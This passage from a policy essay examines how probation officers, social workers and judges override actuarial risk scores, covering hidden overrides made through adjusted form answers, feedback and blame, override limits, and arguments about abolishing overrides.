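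Staff may override a score because they misjudge the risk or, as MHS points out, because they want a different level of supervision. Either motive could lead them to uprate low scorers with serious offences, so an agency can't tell the two apart from override records alone. It could find out by asking staff to record their estimate of the chance of reoffending with each override. If the person belongs to a group that reoffends at 5%, an officer who writes 5% and still raises the level is choosing closer supervision, while one who writes 40% has misjudged the risk. In Sinclair's survey, youth probation officers greatly overestimated sexual recidivism, which suggests that misjudgement is at least part of the problem.

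### Blame and feedback

The public demands to know what went wrong when a child comes to harm. But UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* observes that if an agency involves a family needlessly, the burden falls mostly on the family and few other people see it. Staff therefore have more reason to raise risk levels than to lower them.

The best evidence that blame affects decisions comes from bail judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that judges face less blame for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation after a defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges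 seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon after it. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny affected the judges' decisions without making them noticeably better.

Neither study measured fear of blame directly, and judges who face elections may feel it more than probation officers do. No one appears to have tested whether officers or social workers raise risk ratings less often when their agency protects them from blame. Fear of blame could explain the one-sided pattern of overrides, but so could override rules that mention only dangerous people.

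The idea that poor feedback helps explain why overrides add so little is also an inference. Hall's officer can't tell from his later arrest record whether she was wrong to raise his level. If he is arrested, she was right to worry, and if he isn't, she can believe that the extra visits worked.

Even an officer who kept careful records would learn slowly from her overrides. If she makes five a year, she needs four years to reach 20. An arrest rate of 15% among 20 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so she could not tell whether the people whose risk level she raised were about as risky as their peers or twice as risky. Only an agency that pools many officers' overrides can find out.

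### Overrides that leave no record

*The Goldilocks Problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compares two US states whose child welfare agencies used a risk assessment from the same family of tools as California's. Emily Bosk interviewed 66 workers and supervisors, 35 in one state and 31 in the other.

In the stricter state, the law required staff to use the tool. After a worker substantiated a report, the risk level helped decide how intensively the agency would work with the family and whether the parent's name went on a state register of abuse and neglect. Workers could raise the level but not lower it. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015), the dissertation behind the article, reports that about a third of the 35 chose or changed answers to get the result they wanted.

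Workers could often change a family's risk level through their answers without writing anything plainly false. One item asks whether the main caregiver currently has a substance abuse problem. One worker said he would answer no for a parent who had completed treatment, while some of his colleagues would answer yes. Another described a mother whose former husband had beaten her many times. A worker could answer no to an item about domestic violence because her current relationship was peaceful, or yes because of her history. When the level surprised one investigator, he said, "I've got to go back and fix it." The Marshes' social worker could lower their risk level in the same way, although California's rules forbid her to lower it by an override.

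Workers changed scores in both directions, according to UConn Today, and some did so to keep a parent off the register. Bosk also cites an earlier study in Illinois, where workers inflated scores to get services for families. Better training may not stop this, because the stricter state already calculated scores by computer, defined each item and trained staff extensively.

In the other state, staff had to complete the form, but policy did not tie their decision to the result. Most filled it in after deciding what to do. One investigator estimated that about half the families on her caseload were rated low risk and that the agency was staying involved with them anyway. She did not need to record an override, because no rule required her to close those cases.

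Bosk and Feely attribute the difference to the tool's design and state policy rather than to individual workers. The developers expect agencies to combine the score with professional judgement but give very little guidance on how, so each state made its own rules. The interviewees were volunteers, so the interviews cannot show how often staff alter answers across a state, or whether the altered scores predict better or worse.

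A recorded override rate can be far too low because staff can also change the risk level by adjusting their answers. If a third of an agency's staff do this in one assessment out of five, about 7% of the agency's levels reflect a hidden override, even if its records contain none. California, with a recorded rate of 1.5%, could have several times as many hidden overrides as recorded ones.

Hidden overrides also affect the "unmodified" score that researchers compare with the final level. Suppose honest answers would give an AUC of 0.70, altered answers reduce it to 0.69, and recorded overrides reduce it again to 0.68. Researchers would measure a loss of 0.01, when the true loss is 0.02. If the altered answers had instead raised the AUC to 0.71 and the final AUC was still 0.68, researchers would measure a loss of 0.03 and credit the tool with accuracy that came from the staff.

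A computed score like Allegheny County's avoids this problem because nobody fills in a form. But *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a study of child welfare risk assessments, warns that workers' biases may be embedded in the algorithm. With tools that do use a form, an agency could have a second assessor rescore a random sample of files and could check whether scores bunch just above a cutoff. On the PCRA, an unusual number of 10s and a shortage of 9s would suggest that officers were pushing people into the moderate level.

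### Reasons, approval and ceilings

Federal officers had to write down their reasons for discretionary overrides and get a supervisor's approval, but their overrides still reduced accuracy. The two rules together are evidently not enough, though there was no comparison group, so no one can say whether the overrides would have been worse without them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists both rules among the safeguards that researchers still need to evaluate.

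Supervisors' approval may involve little review. In the less strict of Bosk's two states, a worker said that no supervisor had ever disagreed with her risk assessment, and a supervisor said that she didn't have time to review everything in a file. *What Counts?* (Bosk, 2016) recommends that agencies let staff lower risk levels as well as raise them, and set up expert committees to review the requests. No one has tested such committees on overrides. The closest evidence is the poor record of Minnesota's committee of professionals.

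No direct evidence supports ceilings on override rates. MHS reports that the LS/CMI manual recommends overrides in fewer than 10% of cases. Cohen and colleagues cite a suggestion of 2% to 3% but found no research on the ideal rate. If staff give up overrides at random, halving the rate roughly halves the loss of accuracy, but the remaining overrides are no better. They improve only if staff give up the worst ones first.

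A low override rate does not guarantee good overrides. Accuracy fell among Quebec adults, whose override rate was 6.5%, but rose slightly among Quebec young people, whose rate was 34%. Frechette and Lussier mention a study of the Ontario tool in which accuracy improved when staff overrode 2.7% of risk levels, but those overrides covered only 19 people. A strict limit on overrides might also encourage staff to adjust their answers to the tool's questions instead.

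Feedback to staff is also untested as a way to improve overrides. An agency could follow Meehl's advice and count each year how many of the people whose risk level each office raised had a new arrest, compared with others at the same original level. Green describes asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, which has helped in experiments. But the child welfare teams in Colorado worked in this order, and Eiermann and colleagues found that the teams usually explained away scores that conflicted with their first view.

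### Shorter moves

California allows a discretionary override to raise a family's risk level by only one step. No agency appears to have published a comparison of accuracy before and after it introduced such a limit, but the figures from the first federal study can be used for a rough simulation. The table shows the results when only the risk levels change and the people and arrests stay the same.

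| Rule | AUC for the whole caseload |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 0.696 |
| Overrides as officers made them | 0.673 |
| The same overrides, but never more than one level up | 0.688 |
| The same limit, and nobody raised from low | 0.694 |

Limiting overrides to one step would have recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Also barring overrides that raise people from the low level would have recovered almost nine tenths. Neither rule is more accurate than using the score without overrides. Many of the overrides of more than one step came from the sexual-offence rule, so a limit that applied only to discretionary overrides would recover much less. The simulation assumes that people would have had the same arrests under less supervision.

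### Changing the tool instead

When staff keep making the same exception, the agency can measure the reason for it and add it to the score. The federal system did this when it added a violence section to the PCRA, which brought a small but measured gain in accuracy.

Similarly, specialised tools can replace blanket policy overrides. A tool designed for sexual recidivism would rank the people whom a blanket rule puts at the same risk level, and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's results suggest that it would rank them more accurately than a general tool. No study has compared an agency's accuracy before and after this change, so the evidence for it is strong but indirect.

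Agencies that use the LS/CMI already have much of the data they need to look for new items. Frechette and Lussier list 67 facts that practitioners record without scoring, such as mental health problems, past victimisation and poor motivation for treatment. An agency could test which of these predict recidivism among people with the same score, though many will not. Frechette and Lussier cite research in which more than half of the LS/CMI items they reviewed did not significantly distinguish people who reoffended from those who did not.

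The facts might also matter in combination. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* (2025) applied a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to 45,535 LS/CMI assessments from Quebec to measure how often adding up the items puts people in the wrong category, and which ages and genders this affects most. Such a model could pick up a pattern that experienced staff notice but that is lost in the total score. It could not learn the effect of a fact that almost never occurs, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, so a tool with better items would still miss such cases.

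### Should agencies abolish overrides?

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes a spectrum from people who decide without an algorithm to rules that dictate the outcome. Abolishing overrides would move an agency to the rule-bound end. Cohen and colleagues cite several researchers, including Grove and Meehl, whose work supports purely statistical decisions. Helmus takes the same position on the Static-99R.

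The argument for banning overrides is that real exceptions are too rare to make up for the false ones. Suppose staff move people from a risk level where 10% reoffend to one where 30% do. Some of these people are real exceptions, 80% of whom will reoffend, and the rest will reoffend at the same 10% rate as their peers. Under the Brier score, the overrides improve the forecasts only if more than one in seven is a real exception. Most evidence suggests that staff don't choose that well. But a ban would also stop the few who do, such as the one in ten bail judges who outperformed the tool in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

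Other defences of overrides do not depend on average accuracy. Green, who is critical of human oversight, summarises the case for discretion. Public policies have conflicting goals, rules cannot anticipate every situation, and people expect officials to respond to their circumstances. Someone facing closer supervision may also want to argue their case to a person who can change the decision. The European Union's data protection law reflects this concern by restricting significant decisions that a computer makes alone. But discretion can also be unfair, and Green cites evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

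Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. They often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. The task itself is also awkward, because an agency adopts a tool that predicts better than its staff and then asks the staff to check the tool's predictions.

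Green thinks such policies also do harm, because they make a flawed tool seem safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose it to the front-line workers who use it. If an agency trusts a tool only if staff override it often, Green thinks it should improve the tool or stop using it. Green would also require agencies to show that both the tool and the planned oversight work, and to get public approval, before adopting them.

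This argument is most convincing when an agency relies on overrides to correct a common fault, such as the original PCRA's limited coverage of violence. It is less convincing when an override responds to a rare fact that no redesign could capture. Nor does it justify letting the score decide alone, which Green also rejects. Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments rather than from trained staff handling real cases, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny's hotline staff avoided many of their tool's errors.

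A ban might not work, because Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might manipulate scores to get around it. Bosk's interviews support this warning, since workers who could not officially lower a risk level lowered it by changing their answers.

An agency could instead leave the risk level alone and let staff depart from the supervision that normally goes with it. Hall would stay at low/moderate, and his officer would record that she planned to see him twice a month because of the reported threats. The rating would remain as accurate as the score, and the officer could watch Hall more closely without having to claim that he was more likely to reoffend. No one has tested whether this would improve decisions about supervision.
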